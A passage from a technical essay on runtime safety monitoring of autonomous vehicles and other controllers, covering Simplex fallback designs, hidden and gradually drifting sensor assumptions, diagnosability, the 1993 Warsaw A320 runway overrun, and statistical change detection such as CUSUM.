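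If none of the stored models fits, the system learns a new one from the last few seconds of speed measurements. A theorem gives the number of measurements needed to keep the model's error below a chosen bound with a chosen probability. The learning program always runs alongside the controllers so that a model is ready as early as possible.

Mao and colleagues tested this on AutoRally, a driving research platform, using a simulated one-fifth-scale truck. The truck drove in a straight line over dirt at a target speed of 12 m/s and over grass at 10 m/s, then onto snow, for which it had no model. Seven metres before the snow, the target fell to 1 m/s. The system used the first two seconds on the snow to learn a model and then raised the target to 3.9 m/s. Wheel slip stayed within its limits throughout. A fallback that compensated for errors but did not learn a new model lost control of speed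 and slip on the snow.

The early slowdown matters because the system doesn't update its model-based commands until the new model is ready. It has no reliable model from which to calculate them, and the learning method requires a constant command while it collects data. At 1 m/s the truck covers about 2 m in those two seconds, but at 10 m/s it would cover 20 m. The slowdown depends on an explicit assumption that the sensors accurately detect the driving environment. If they misidentified ice as wet asphalt, the truck would reach the ice at full speed with the wrong model.

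The learned model's error can also exceed its bound, with a chance of up to 30% at the 0.7 confidence level the team chose for the snow. The proofs also assume a limit on the remaining disturbances and a minimum time between switches. The braking car could use the same idea to choose between its 36 m and 70 m thresholds if it identified the wet road before it needed to brake.

### A separate obstacle detector

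A fallback can also fail because it receives the same wrong information about its surroundings as the advanced controller. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews investigators' reports on four fatal crashes involving automated driving. In three, the car's software did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ignored the person as a result. A verified braking controller that gets its distances from the same software will not brake for an obstacle the software does not report.

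Perception Simplex therefore gives the safety layer its own detector, which uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The detector calculates the slope between the points that neighbouring beams hit. The slope is near zero on a flat road and rises sharply at the face of an obstacle, so the detector treats a change of more than 10 degrees as an obstacle. It doesn't identify the object, because avoiding a collision requires knowing only the object's distance and the part of the road it blocks.

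Since this is geometry, Bansal and colleagues can prove how tall an obstacle must be for the program to detect it at a given distance. If the neural network has missed an obstacle that the safety layer detects, and the car could hit it before stopping, the safety layer brakes. This works as long as the car drives no faster than

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the car's deceleration, L the computing delay and D the distance available for stopping. In the team's simulator, a was 7.5 m/s² and L was 0.01 seconds, which gave a limit of 17.71 m/s. This corresponds to a D of about 21 m, although the LiDAR's range was 100 m, because the proof guarantees detection of a low obstacle only at short distances.

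The team ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle. Below the speed limit, a car whose network had missed the vehicle did as well as one that braked from the start. Above the limit, it had more collisions. In clear-weather recordings from Waymo's cars, 7,565 obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison flagged 163 of them as possibly missed. The team inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the program had split into two boxes, leaving no missed obstacles.

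The 0.01-second computing time used to set the speed limit looks optimistic, because the team measured a worst case of about 0.048 seconds for the safety layer. The longer delay lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 m/s.

The braking assumption matters far more. If the road allows braking at only 3 m/s², the same formula gives a limit of 11.2 m/s, and a car driving at 17.71 m/s would hit the obstacle at about 13.7 m/s. A separate detector removes the dependence on the neural network but does not solve the wet-road problem.

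The guarantee also requires stationary obstacles above a minimum height and communication without delays or losses. The laser beams must return from whatever they hit, so the detector can miss very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. By the team's rule of thumb, haze cuts the LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. At a range of 1 m, the speed limit falls to 3.6 m/s, but the car must detect the fog to apply that limit, and the team leaves this to other systems.

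### Using the network's output safely

Perception Simplex often brakes for obstacles beside the car's path because its safety layer can't locate the lanes. The neural network can, but safety standards generally forbid a verified layer from using unverified information. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) works out when an exception is acceptable.

They draw the software as a graph in which an arrow from one function to another means that a fault in the first can spread to the second. They then compare each function with the one that the safety layer guards, in this case the network's obstacle detector:

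- **Upstream functions** feed the obstacle detector, as image preprocessing does. The safety layer must not use them, because a single fault could then disable both the detector and its backup.
- **Independent functions** have no path to or from the obstacle detector. The safety layer may use them. If only the obstacle detector fails, the original guarantee still applies.
- **Downstream functions** receive the detector's output. Using them would create a loop that the analysis does not cover, so the design excludes them.

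Lane detection is considered independent. When it has lane information, the safety layer brakes for an undetected obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores those further away.

In simulations with an obstacle in the car's lane, the network alone crashed in all ten runs, while both Simplex designs stopped every time. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, there were no crashes, but Perception Simplex finished only one of ten routes, compared with seven for Synergistic Simplex. In a separate simulator, the safety layer sent the location of a missed obstacle to the route planner so the car could drive around it. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. The team has not yet tested both directions of communication in one system.

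The better performance depends on the extra assumption that lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, since it may drift into oncoming traffic, and that neither design promises safety in that case. But if the car also fails to detect an obstacle, Perception Simplex still brakes, while Synergistic Simplex may only release the throttle. If both functions fail and each fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each arrow, the team's formulas give a 50% chance of a system failure with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 75% with the network alone.

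Both functions could well fail together. The definition of independence rules out a path between them but not a common source. In the tested system, one network detects both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and LiDAR data, and the safety layer also uses LiDAR. The team assumes that no sensor fails.

### Finding the overlap

Before deployment, designers can look for shared assumptions by listing what the monitor, the switching rule and the fallback each assume, and marking every assumption that appears more than once. The table does this for the braking car, with a monitor that calculates deceleration from consecutive speed readings. The last column assumes that the car approaches at a steady 20 m/s.

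| Assumption | Monitor | Switching rule | Fallback | Result if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking delivers 6 m/s² | Checks it | Relies on it | Relies on it | At 3 m/s², the alarm comes during braking and the car hits the obstacle at 13.6 m/s |
| The speed reading is correct | Relies on it | Relies on it | Does not use it | If it is always 2 m/s too low, there is no alarm and the car hits at about 7 m/s |
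| The distance reading is correct | Does not use it | Relies on it | Does not use it | If it is 5 m too long, there is no alarm and the car hits at about 5 m/s |
| The computer responds every 0.1 s | Relies on it | Relies on it | Relies on it | If it stalls for 0.5 s at the threshold, the car hits at about 9 m/s |

The monitor and the switching rule both depend on the speed sensor, an overlap that is easy to miss. A constant error in the sensor cancels out when the monitor subtracts one reading from the next, so the deceleration looks normal while the switching rule acts too late. A second speed sensor of a different type would expose the error.

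The list also needs a column for causes, because assumptions about different components can fail together. Perception Simplex separately assumes good braking and a clear view, and mist with a wet road can violate both. With 3 m/s² of braking and a LiDAR range of 10 m, its safe speed falls from 17.7 to 7.7 m/s.

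## Assumptions that cannot be observed

The braking car can slow down for mist or a wet road only if it detects them. While the car holds its speed, its distance and speed readings may be exactly the same on a wet road as on a dry one. A monitor computes its verdict from those readings, so it gives the same verdict on both roads, and the switching rule chooses the same controller. Suppose the car is 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. It can safely continue if the road is dry, because it needs 33.3 m to stop, but if the road is wet it needs 66.7 m and is already too close.

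If an assumption holds in one run and fails in another, but both runs have produced the same observations so far, no monitor can tell them apart yet. A faster computer doesn't help, because the monitor hasn't received the information that would distinguish them. The system can still be safe if one command suits both runs. For example, a car that starts braking at 70 m stops in time on either road. But if the runs need different commands, every switching rule will give the wrong command in at least one of them.

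### How long an error stays hidden

A fault is diagnosable if an observer who knows the system's model can always eventually infer that the fault occurred. Bollig illustrates this with four small systems. At each step, a system emits a signal p, a signal r, or nothing. An error may occur at some step, but the observer sees only the signals. As long as no error occurs, all four systems emit p at every step.

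| System | Signals from the step in which the error occurs | When the observer can be certain |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | p twice, then r forever | Two steps after the error |
| S₂ | p forever | Never |
| S₃ | Nothing once, then p forever | Immediately |
| S₄ | p for any finite number of steps, then r forever | Eventually, but with no fixed limit |

The car has faults of all these kinds. A distance sensor that always reads 5 m too long behaves like S₂, because its reading still falls at the right rate as the car approaches the obstacle. An observer who counts the steps notices the gap in S₃, but one who records only the signals, without a clock, sees an unbroken series of p. Similarly, if a component must send a message in every control cycle, a missing message reveals a crash. The wet road resembles S₄, since the loss of grip shows when the controller next brakes hard, which may be a second or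 an hour later.

Bollig writes the strict form of diagnosability, with a maximum delay of D steps, as

G(e → Xᴰ K P e)

The formula requires that, at every point in a run (G), if an error e occurs, then D steps later (Xᴰ) the observer knows (K) that an error has occurred in the past (P). The observer knows something when it is true in every run of the model that fits the observations. S₁ satisfies the formula with D = 2 and S₃ with D = 0. S₄ satisfies only a weaker formula, in which "eventually" replaces the fixed delay. Bollig proves that the model satisfies the fixed-delay formula exactly when there is a monitor that detects every error within D steps and never raises a false alarm.

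A fallback controller needs the strict form, which limits the detection delay. Suppose a car's distance sensor freezes at 20 m/s and the monitor takes D control cycles to notice. The car travels 2 m per cycle and then needs 33.3 m to brake, so the switching rule can let it continue at that speed only if the gap is at least 33.3 + 2D metres. That is 37.3 m for D = 2 and 53.3 m for D = 10. If the delay has no limit, no gap is large enough, even if the monitor is certain to detect the failure eventually.

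Dividing the signals among several monitors can also hide an error. In another of Bollig's examples, the first step produces signal p₁, signal p₂ or an error. One monitor receives only p₁ and the other only p₂. When the error occurs, neither receives anything, so each can't distinguish the error from the arrival of the other's signal. A single monitor with both inputs would detect the error at once.

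### Checking a model before deployment

Engineers can check diagnosability before deployment by searching the model for a pair of runs that defeats every monitor. According to Bollig's theorem, a delay of D steps is too short exactly when there are two runs in which

- an error occurs in the first run at some step k,
- no error occurs in the second run up to step k + D, and
- the observations are identical up to step k + D.

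A program can look for such a pair by running two copies of the model side by side and keeping only the steps in which both give the same observation. A model with n states has at most n² pairs of states, so the search takes polynomial time.

The search also shows why a limit on the delay often follows without a separate assumption. If a faulty copy and a fault-free copy can stay in step for more than n² steps, some pair of states must repeat. The copies could then go round that loop forever, and the error would never show. So in an ordinary finite-state model, an error that always shows eventually also shows within a fixed number of steps. This argument doesn't apply to S₄ because its model adds a condition that r must come eventually, which rules out the endless loop without limiting the wait. An engineer should be suspicious of such a condition, because no finite series of observations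 could contradict it.

The result of the check depends on which runs the model includes. If an engineer adds a fault-free run to the water-heater model in which somebody pours in cold water, that run produces the same observations as the heater fault, so a drop in temperature no longer proves that the fault occurred. A proof of diagnosability therefore also depends on assumptions about the environment.

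The model must also describe what the sensors would report in each run, which is difficult for cameras. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a trained model that generates images. It settles every case of an emergency-braking benchmark with greyscale images, and over 80% of the state space of a colour version that nobody had solved before. The guarantees hold for the system with generated images, and how far they transfer to the real system depends on how closely those images match the camera's. A diagnosability check on such a model would depend on the same match.

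### The landing at Warsaw

When no sensor measures a condition directly, engineers infer it from signals that usually accompany it. The drone monitor's test for photographs could be stricter than necessary because a false alarm did little harm. An aircraft has no similarly safe side to err on when it determines whether it is on the ground.

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two people died. The aircraft could slow down using spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift), thrust reversers on the engines, and wheel brakes. Fully deploying the spoilers or reversers in flight would be dangerous, so its automatic systems released them only when their signals indicated a landing. The table gives the conditions listed in the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation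 Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

| Device | Condition for use |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main landing-gear legs are compressed, which takes at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both turn faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Both main legs are compressed |
| Wheel brakes, in their normal mode | The wheels on both main legs turn faster than 80% of a computed reference speed |

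Other crews had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots approached faster than normal. By then the wind had turned into a tailwind above the aircraft's limit. The pilot banked to the right to counter a crosswind, and the right wheels touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway. The left landing gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. The spoilers and reversers started to work only then, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

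*Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) estimates that when the nose wheel touched down at 149 knots, the wings still carried 49.5 of the aircraft's almost 59 tonnes. That left about 9 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 tonnes needed to compress both main legs. The analysis also estimates that the spoilers would have been about four seconds late even if the wings had been level.

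The wheel-speed test was supposed to work even if the landing-gear legs were not compressed. Leyman argues that the light load, worn tyres and flooded runway made the tyres aquaplane, sliding on a film of water without spinning fast enough. The Main Commission also found that the aircraft had probably aquaplaned from the start of its roll, but did not connect this with the spoilers deploying late.

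According to Leyman, the two tests for the spoilers were poor backups for each other. Both relied on the assumption that a landed aircraft presses its wheels firmly onto the runway, and a fast landing on a wet surface violated it. Nothing on board checked that assumption, and the crew could not override the result. The Commission recommended that Airbus consider an emergency override.

The test was one of several causes. The Commission blamed the crew's decisions and added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of its brakes. Leyman calculates that a test requiring contact from only one main leg and the nose leg would have stopped the aircraft after 2,745 m, just before the end of the runway. Without aquaplaning it would have stopped after about 2,350 m, and a landing within the airline's limits on airspeed and tailwind would have taken about 2,225 m.

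### Estimating a hidden assumption

If a monitor cannot establish whether an assumption holds, it can still estimate the probability that it does. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, proposes this for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the seabed and avoids obstacles. The vehicle's proof assumes that its sonar software measures the distance to an obstacle with an error of at most ε. The vehicle cannot check this directly because it has no way to measure the distance other than the same sonar.

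They start by working out which assumptions matter in which situation. The proof always requires that the vehicle is in a state covered by the verification (A1), that it moves as the model predicts (A2), and that it locates the pipeline accurately (A4). If the software reports an obstacle, the reported distance must be accurate (A3) and the obstacle must be real (A6). If the software reports none, it must not have missed one (A5). The guarantee therefore applies if

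A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ ((obstacle reported ∧ A3 ∧ A6) ∨ (none reported ∧ A5))

The formula printed in the paper swaps A5 and A6, which contradicts the explanation next to it. Requiring all six assumptions to hold at all times would be simpler but would cause needless alarms.

The same group develops the method in a second paper. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. The monitor is calibrated if these numbers match frequencies. For example, among all the moments when it outputs 0.8, the assumption should hold in 80%. Raw scores are often wrong, so the team corrects them using recorded runs in which it is known whether the assumption held. A raw score m becomes

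m′ = 1 / (1 + e^(c·log(m/(1 − m)) + d))

where c and d are the values that fit the recordings best. With c = −1 and d = 0 the score stays the same, while c = −0.5 and d = 0 would reduce an overconfident 0.9 to 0.75. The fit can also penalise overestimates more heavily than underestimates, because a missed alarm is worse than a false one.

### Combining two scores

Suppose two calibrated monitors each check one assumption and output 90% confidence that it holds. The combined confidence depends on whether the guarantee needs both assumptions or only one, and on how often the assumptions fail together.

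| How the assumptions fail | Guarantee needs both | Guarantee needs either one |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 81% | 99% |
| Always together | 90% | 90% |
| Never together | 80% | 100% |

Engineers get the first row by multiplying probabilities. If the guarantee needs both assumptions, multiplying does little harm here, because the true value lies between 80% and 90%. If either assumption is enough, as with redundant sensors, a common cause raises the chance that both fail from 1% to 10%. A system that multiplies the probabilities and switches to its fallback below 95% would then wrongly stay with the advanced controller.

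Ruchkin and colleagues write that treating assumptions as independent is conservative unless they share a cause of violation. That applies when the guarantee needs only one of the assumptions to hold. When it needs both, as in their two experiments, a shared cause means that multiplying the assumptions' probabilities underestimates the chance that both hold, which is cautious. Multiplying overestimates that chance when a violation of one assumption makes a violation of the other less likely.

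At Warsaw, either of the two signals was enough to satisfy the spoiler tests. If each signal failed in 1% of landings and the failures were independent, both would fail in one landing in 10,000. If they failed in the same fast, wet landings, both would fail in one in 100.

For the product M₁M₂ of two scores, the team proves an upper limit on the average calibration error:

max(4e₁e₂, √(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂)

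Here e₁ and e₂ are the largest calibration errors of the two monitors, and Var is the variance of their scores. If both errors are 0.05 and both variances are 0.04, the combined confidence is wrong by at most 0.14 on average. With the same errors, the limit on the worst overestimate is 0.30, for a combined confidence of 0.55. Both limits require the assumptions to be independent once the combined score is known, along with other conditions that the team found plausible but did not prove.

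These limits apply to the probability that the assumptions hold, which is not the same as the probability that the system is safe, because a violation may do no harm. To limit the average error about safety, the team has to add to these limits the probability that a run is safe despite violating the assumptions and the probability that a safe run lies outside the model. Overestimates need no such correction if the assumptions are sufficient for safety, because the combined score then overestimates the probability of safety by no more than it overestimates the probability that the assumptions hold.

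### Two experiments

In the first experiment, a simulated car with a weak engine had to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps, which required first driving up the opposite slope to gain speed. The proof for its neural controller assumed a suitable combination of starting position and sensor noise, and the less steep of two possible hills. The simulator chose the steeper hill about half the time. The team recorded 2,002 runs.

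The second experiment used a detailed simulator of the underwater vehicle, which had to stay between 10 and 50 m from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. One assumption covered the vehicle's position and heading, and the other covered its motion. On average, a fin got stuck in a third of the 194 runs and limited the vehicle's turns.

The table shows how well each score predicted safety. The average error is the average gap between confidence and the actual frequency of safety. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen safe moment gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

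| Monitor | Car: average error | Car: ranking | Vehicle: average error | Vehicle: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions (car) or position (vehicle) alone | 0.285 | 0.70 | 0.111 | 0.80 |
| Motion alone | 0.241 | 0.67 | 0.239 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.78 | 0.107 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.74 | 0.188 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.76 | 0.079 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.328 | 0.76 | 0.140 | 0.92 |

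Every combination ranked the moments better than either monitor alone. The last two methods had the advantage of learning from recordings of both monitors running together, which the product does not need. Assumption failures were also a good sign of danger. When an assumption was false, the car succeeded in only 18% of cases and the vehicle stayed safe in only 6%.

A score like this is a weak switching rule, though. The product still put roughly one pair in five in the wrong order, and in its worst range it overestimated safety by about 0.18 in both experiments. Penalising overestimates removed them for the underwater vehicle but tripled the average error to 0.31. It barely helped for the car, because the motion monitor became more overconfident when its confidence was already above 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the confidence as an early warning and leaving the final decision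 to something else.

### Outside the calibration data

The team tuned its monitors on a random half of the recordings and tested them on the other half. The test conditions were therefore the same as the calibration conditions, and the guarantees from calibration hold only in that case.

A small example shows what can happen elsewhere. Suppose a fin gets stuck in a third of missions, and a certain reading is three times as likely with a working fin as with a stuck one. After that reading, the probability that the fin works is

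(2/3 × 3) / (2/3 × 3 + 1/3) ≈ 86%

If the vehicle moves to waters where weeds jam the fin in two thirds of missions, the same reading implies only a 60% chance that the fin works. The monitor still reports 86% because its input has not changed. If the reading is equally likely with a working or a jammed fin, as with the error in S₂, the monitor can only report the share of working fins in its calibration data. Estimation assigns the same probability to runs the monitor cannot distinguish, so it cannot show which of them satisfy the assumption.

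It's also debatable whether such a probability exists. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) points out that it is defined only if somebody drew the system at random from a known population, whereas engineers design systems. The monitors in that paper give a verdict and a confidence level without requiring such a population, but they must observe every state the system passes through, so they can't check hidden conditions.

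*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) tries to account for changes in the environment. It describes the errors of a neural perception system as ranges of probabilities and verifies the whole system for every value in those ranges. It then measures how well the ranges fit a new environment and weakens the safety guarantee if they probably don't fit. This requires data from the new environment, so the method cannot protect the system during its first minutes there.

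### Sensors, probes and worst cases

An extra sensor helps if its readings differ between two runs that otherwise look the same. For example, a switch on the nose leg would have registered the landing at Warsaw several seconds earlier. The new sensor must not fail for the same reason as the old one. Perception Simplex gave its fallback a separate obstacle detector for this reason.

The system can also test an assumption by acting. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 paper, recommends that AI systems actively gather data about their environment and update their models from it. The braking car could test its brakes at a harmless moment by commanding 4 m/s² for half a second. Its speed would fall by 2 m/s on a dry road and by 1.5 m/s on a road that allows only 3 m/s². If each speed reading may be off by 0.1 m/s, the measured drop would be between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s on the dry road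 and between 1.3 and 1.7 m/s on the other, so a single test can distinguish them. Repeating the test every minute limits the delay in detecting reduced braking to about a minute, when it would otherwise be unlimited. But the passengers feel every test, and a good result on one stretch of road does not prove that the car can brake as hard on the next.

Worst-case design treats the hidden assumption as always false instead of trying to detect when it fails. The car's 70 m threshold is an example. This approach works only if designers know how bad the worst case is and a single command is safe in all cases. At Warsaw no single command was safe in all cases, because withholding the spoilers was dangerous on the ground and releasing them was dangerous in the air.

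A milder version keeps the assumption but limits the damage when it fails. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) discusses software that generates controllers from an assume-guarantee contract. A generated controller can satisfy its contract by forcing the environment to break the assumptions. The paper recommends being sceptical of assumptions about physical components and using methods that satisfy the guarantees as well as possible after an assumption fails.

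### Proofs that need only visible assumptions

Engineers usually write the proof first and then look for a way to monitor its assumptions. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) instead uses an algorithm to derive, from the system's controller and sensors, an assumption that is sufficient for safety and that the system can check while it runs. If the assumption is violated, the alarm must come early enough for the system to react before the safety property fails.

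Seshia's first example is a self-driving car travelling at 20 m/s past a line of slow cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. The original requirement is that the car never touches anything, but no monitor can check a requirement about objects it has not detected. Seshia therefore replaces it with a requirement about detected objects over the next few seconds. The replacement is sound here because the LiDAR covers the whole scene and, by assumption, measures perfectly. With a braking distance of 40 m, only the two nearest cars matter. The self-driving car can avoid a collision if the nearest car moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the second at less than 0.5 m/s. The LiDAR can measure both speeds, and the self-driving car rechecks the limits every few milliseconds.

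Seshia derived these limits by hand, allowing two seconds for the car to stop. But a car braking at a constant rate from 20 m/s takes four seconds to stop in 40 m, which would roughly halve the limit for the second car. Mistakes like this are a good reason to want an algorithm, and Seshia describes one for a simpler problem.

In that problem, car A has to keep car B in view on a road divided into squares, while car C may cut in and block the view. The algorithm treats the environment as an opponent and builds a graph of all the ways it can force a failure. Among the sets of moves that could be forbidden to prevent this, at least T steps before any failure, it then finds the set with the lowest total weight. The assumption is that the environment makes none of these moves. With T = 1, the algorithm forbids three combined moves of B and C from their starting squares. If the monitor detects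 one of them, it alerts the human driver one step before car A could lose sight of car B.

The derived assumption may be stricter than safety requires, in which case the system raises extra alarms. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, which introduced the idea, accepts this in exchange for being able to monitor the assumption. Seshia also lists practical limits: the graph grows too large for complicated systems, the road has to be divided into squares, and the model of the sensors is very simple.

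*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies similar reasoning to neural perception. It first checks that the rest of the system is safe when perception is perfect, then computes the weakest condition on the perception network's outputs that keeps the system safe. Proving that the network always meets this condition is infeasible, so a monitor checks the outputs during operation.

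Seshia's guarantee still relies on one thing the monitor does not check, the sensor model, which specifies the readings the sensors can produce. Seshia expects this model to be easier to get right than a model of the world, because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments. That seems reasonable for a LiDAR in clear weather, but less so when the surroundings change how a sensor behaves, as happened in Warsaw when water affected the wheels.

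## Assumptions that fail gradually

A gradual violation is the failure of an assumption through many small changes, each of which looks normal. A sensor that breaks often gives a reading that fits no model in the next cycle, but one that loses a little accuracy every day may never give such a reading. Brake pads also wear out gradually, without failing on any particular day. Unlike the hidden faults in the previous section, a gradual violation often leaves evidence in the readings, but this evidence is spread over many control cycles, and a monitor that examines one cycle at a time can miss all of it.

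### How small errors add up

A monitor that compares each reading with the previous one must allow for sensor error. If a sensor may be off by up to Δ, one reading may be Δ too low and the next Δ too high, so the monitor has to accept any change within 2Δ of the change the model predicts.

Mitsch and Platzer calculate how far the true value can drift under such a check. Over n cycles without an alarm, the readings can move away from the model's prediction by 2Δn. The true value may also differ from the first reading by Δ and from the last by Δ. The total drift can therefore reach

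2Δn + 2Δ = 2Δ(n + 1)

which grows with every cycle.

One example is a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. Its proof assumes that the other aircraft flies at a constant speed. The true speed is 0.5 in the example's units, and the sensor may be off by 0.1. Up to time 5, the readings scatter around 0.5. The true speed then starts to drift, but the monitor accepts the readings at times 6 and 7 because each is within 0.2 of the one before. It raises an alarm only at time 8, when the reading changes by more than 0.2. If no change had been that large, the speed could have drifted by up to 20.2 after 100 cycles, about 40 times its original value, without an alarm.

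The remedy is to carry an estimate through the whole history. The monitor keeps a range that must contain the true value if the model is right. In each cycle, it shifts the range by the change the model predicts and then discards every value that is more than Δ from the new reading. For a constant speed, let l and u be the lowest and highest possible values of the true speed minus the latest reading. When the reading changes from ŷ₀ to ŷ, the bounds change from l₀ and u₀ to

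l = max(−Δ, ŷ₀ − ŷ + l₀) and u = min(Δ, ŷ₀ − ŷ + u₀)

Suppose the first three readings are 0.45, 0.58 and 0.70. The first allows speeds from 0.35 to 0.55, and the second narrows this to 0.48 to 0.55. The third allows only speeds from 0.60 to 0.80, so no constant speed fits all three, and the monitor raises an alarm. A monitor that compared only neighbouring readings would have accepted them, because the steps of 0.13 and 0.12 are each small enough to fit a constant speed.

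For this check, the monitor stores only two numbers, however long the history is. The range never widens and usually narrows as readings accumulate, so the controller can use a smaller safety margin.

### A drifting sensor in the tank

The same two checks behave differently when the water tank from the ModelPlex example has a drifting sensor. The tank holds 1 litre, and its sensor should be accurate to within Δ = 0.02 litres. The controller never fills the tank past a reading of 0.90 litres, leaving a safety margin of 0.10 litres. Suppose the sensor starts accurate but reads a further 0.01 litres too low in each cycle, with no other error.

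Both checks allow the measured change to differ from the modelled change by up to 2Δ = 0.04 litres. The pairwise check measures the change from the previous reading, and the history check measures it from the start.

| Cycle | True level at a reading of 0.90 | Difference in the pairwise check | Difference in the history check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No alarm |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.03 | No alarm, although the sensor is now outside its ±0.02 |
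| 4 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.04 | No alarm |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 | The history check raises an alarm |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | The margin is gone, and the pairwise check has raised no alarm |

The pairwise check never fires, however long the drift continues. The history check fires at cycle 5, with half the margin left. That is two cycles after the sensor's error exceeded its stated accuracy, because the first reading could have been 0.02 too high. Mitsch and Platzer's safety theorem doesn't cover this fault, since the theorem assumes that the sensor stays within Δ. The history check still detects the fault because the readings stop fitting the model.

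Now suppose the model permits a leak of up to 0.01 litres per cycle. A tank that leaks at that rate, measured by an accurate sensor, produces the same readings as an intact tank with the drifting sensor, which reads too low. The two runs are indistinguishable in the sense described in the previous section. Because a permitted leak could account for every reading, the history check never fires either, and the margin is still gone at cycle 10.

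Atarmla (2026) proves a general version of this result in *The Price of Self-Calibration*. If a monitor must tolerate any drift of up to v per cycle, in either direction, it can miss a fault that grows by up to 2v per cycle. In the tank, suppose v = 0.01, rain adds 0.01 litres per cycle, and the sensor reads too low by a further 0.02 litres each cycle. The readings fall by 0.01 per cycle, just as they would with a permitted leak and an accurate sensor. The monitor must not raise an alarm for the leak, so it also raises none for the fault, which now uses up the margin in five cycles.

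The proof applies to every possible monitor and any number of readings. It depends on how fast the fault grows, not how large it becomes. The result describes the worst case, though, because a fault that grows faster than v stays hidden only while the tolerated drift runs in the opposite direction. Without the rain, the readings would fall by 0.02 per cycle, a drop that no permitted leak could cause.

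### Adding up weak evidence

The history check treats every sensor error within ±Δ as equally plausible, so it reacts only when the readings become impossible. Real sensor errors are usually small and only occasionally large. A statistical test can use this difference in frequency to detect a change while every reading is still possible.

The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Let x be the difference between a reading and the model's prediction, in standard deviations of the sensor's normal noise. Suppose the noise has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and a fault would shift its average by μ. The monitor keeps a score S, which starts at zero, and updates it after each reading:

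S ← max(0, S + μx − μ²/2)

The added term is the logarithm of how many times more likely the reading is with the fault than without it. This term averages −μ²/2 without the fault, so the score keeps falling back to zero, and +μ²/2 with the fault, so the score climbs. The monitor raises an alarm when the score S reaches ln γ, which guarantees an average of at least γ cycles between false alarms.

Since the score has to climb to ln γ in steps that average μ²/2, the detection delay is roughly

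2·ln(γ)/μ² cycles

*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) summarises the theory behind this formula. Page invented CUSUM, Lorden showed that no other method has a shorter worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare, and Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal with a suitable threshold. The table gives the approximate delays in control cycles. With a cycle of 0.1 seconds, 1,000 cycles take 100 seconds and a million take about 28 hours.

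| Shift in standard deviations | One false alarm per 1,000 cycles | One false alarm per million cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 111 |
| 0.1 | 1,380 | 2,760 |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the detection delay, but a shift one tenth the size takes a hundred times as long to detect. At 0.1 seconds per cycle, a delay of 2,760 cycles is more than four and a half minutes.

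CUSUM also has to be tuned to roughly the right shift. If an engineer sets μ = 1 and the real shift is 0.1, each reading adds 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 on average, so the score keeps falling back to zero and any alarm happens mostly by chance. Liang and colleagues study a version that tries a range of possible faults after each reading and uses whichever fits best.

They also extend the theory to faults that grow. If g(n) is the average evidence collected in the first n cycles of a fault, the delay is approximately the n at which g(n) reaches ln γ. For a shift that grows by c standard deviations per cycle, g(n) is about c²n³/6, so the delay is about

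(6·ln(γ)/c²)^(1/3) cycles

With γ = one million and c = 0.01, detection takes 94 cycles, and the shift has by then reached 0.94 standard deviations. With c = 0.001, detection takes 436 cycles, but the shift has reached only 0.44 standard deviations. A slower drift takes longer to detect, but the shift is smaller when the test detects it. Slowness alone therefore doesn't stop a good cumulative test from working. The test fails when its baseline is wrong or when the model allows the drift.

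### Detection against the remaining time

An alarm is useful only if the fallback controller can still save the system. Measured from the start of the violation, the condition is

detection delay + switching time < time left in the recoverable region

In the tank example, the history check takes five cycles. If the fallback needs one more cycle to start draining, it takes effect at cycle 6, before the margin runs out at cycle 10.

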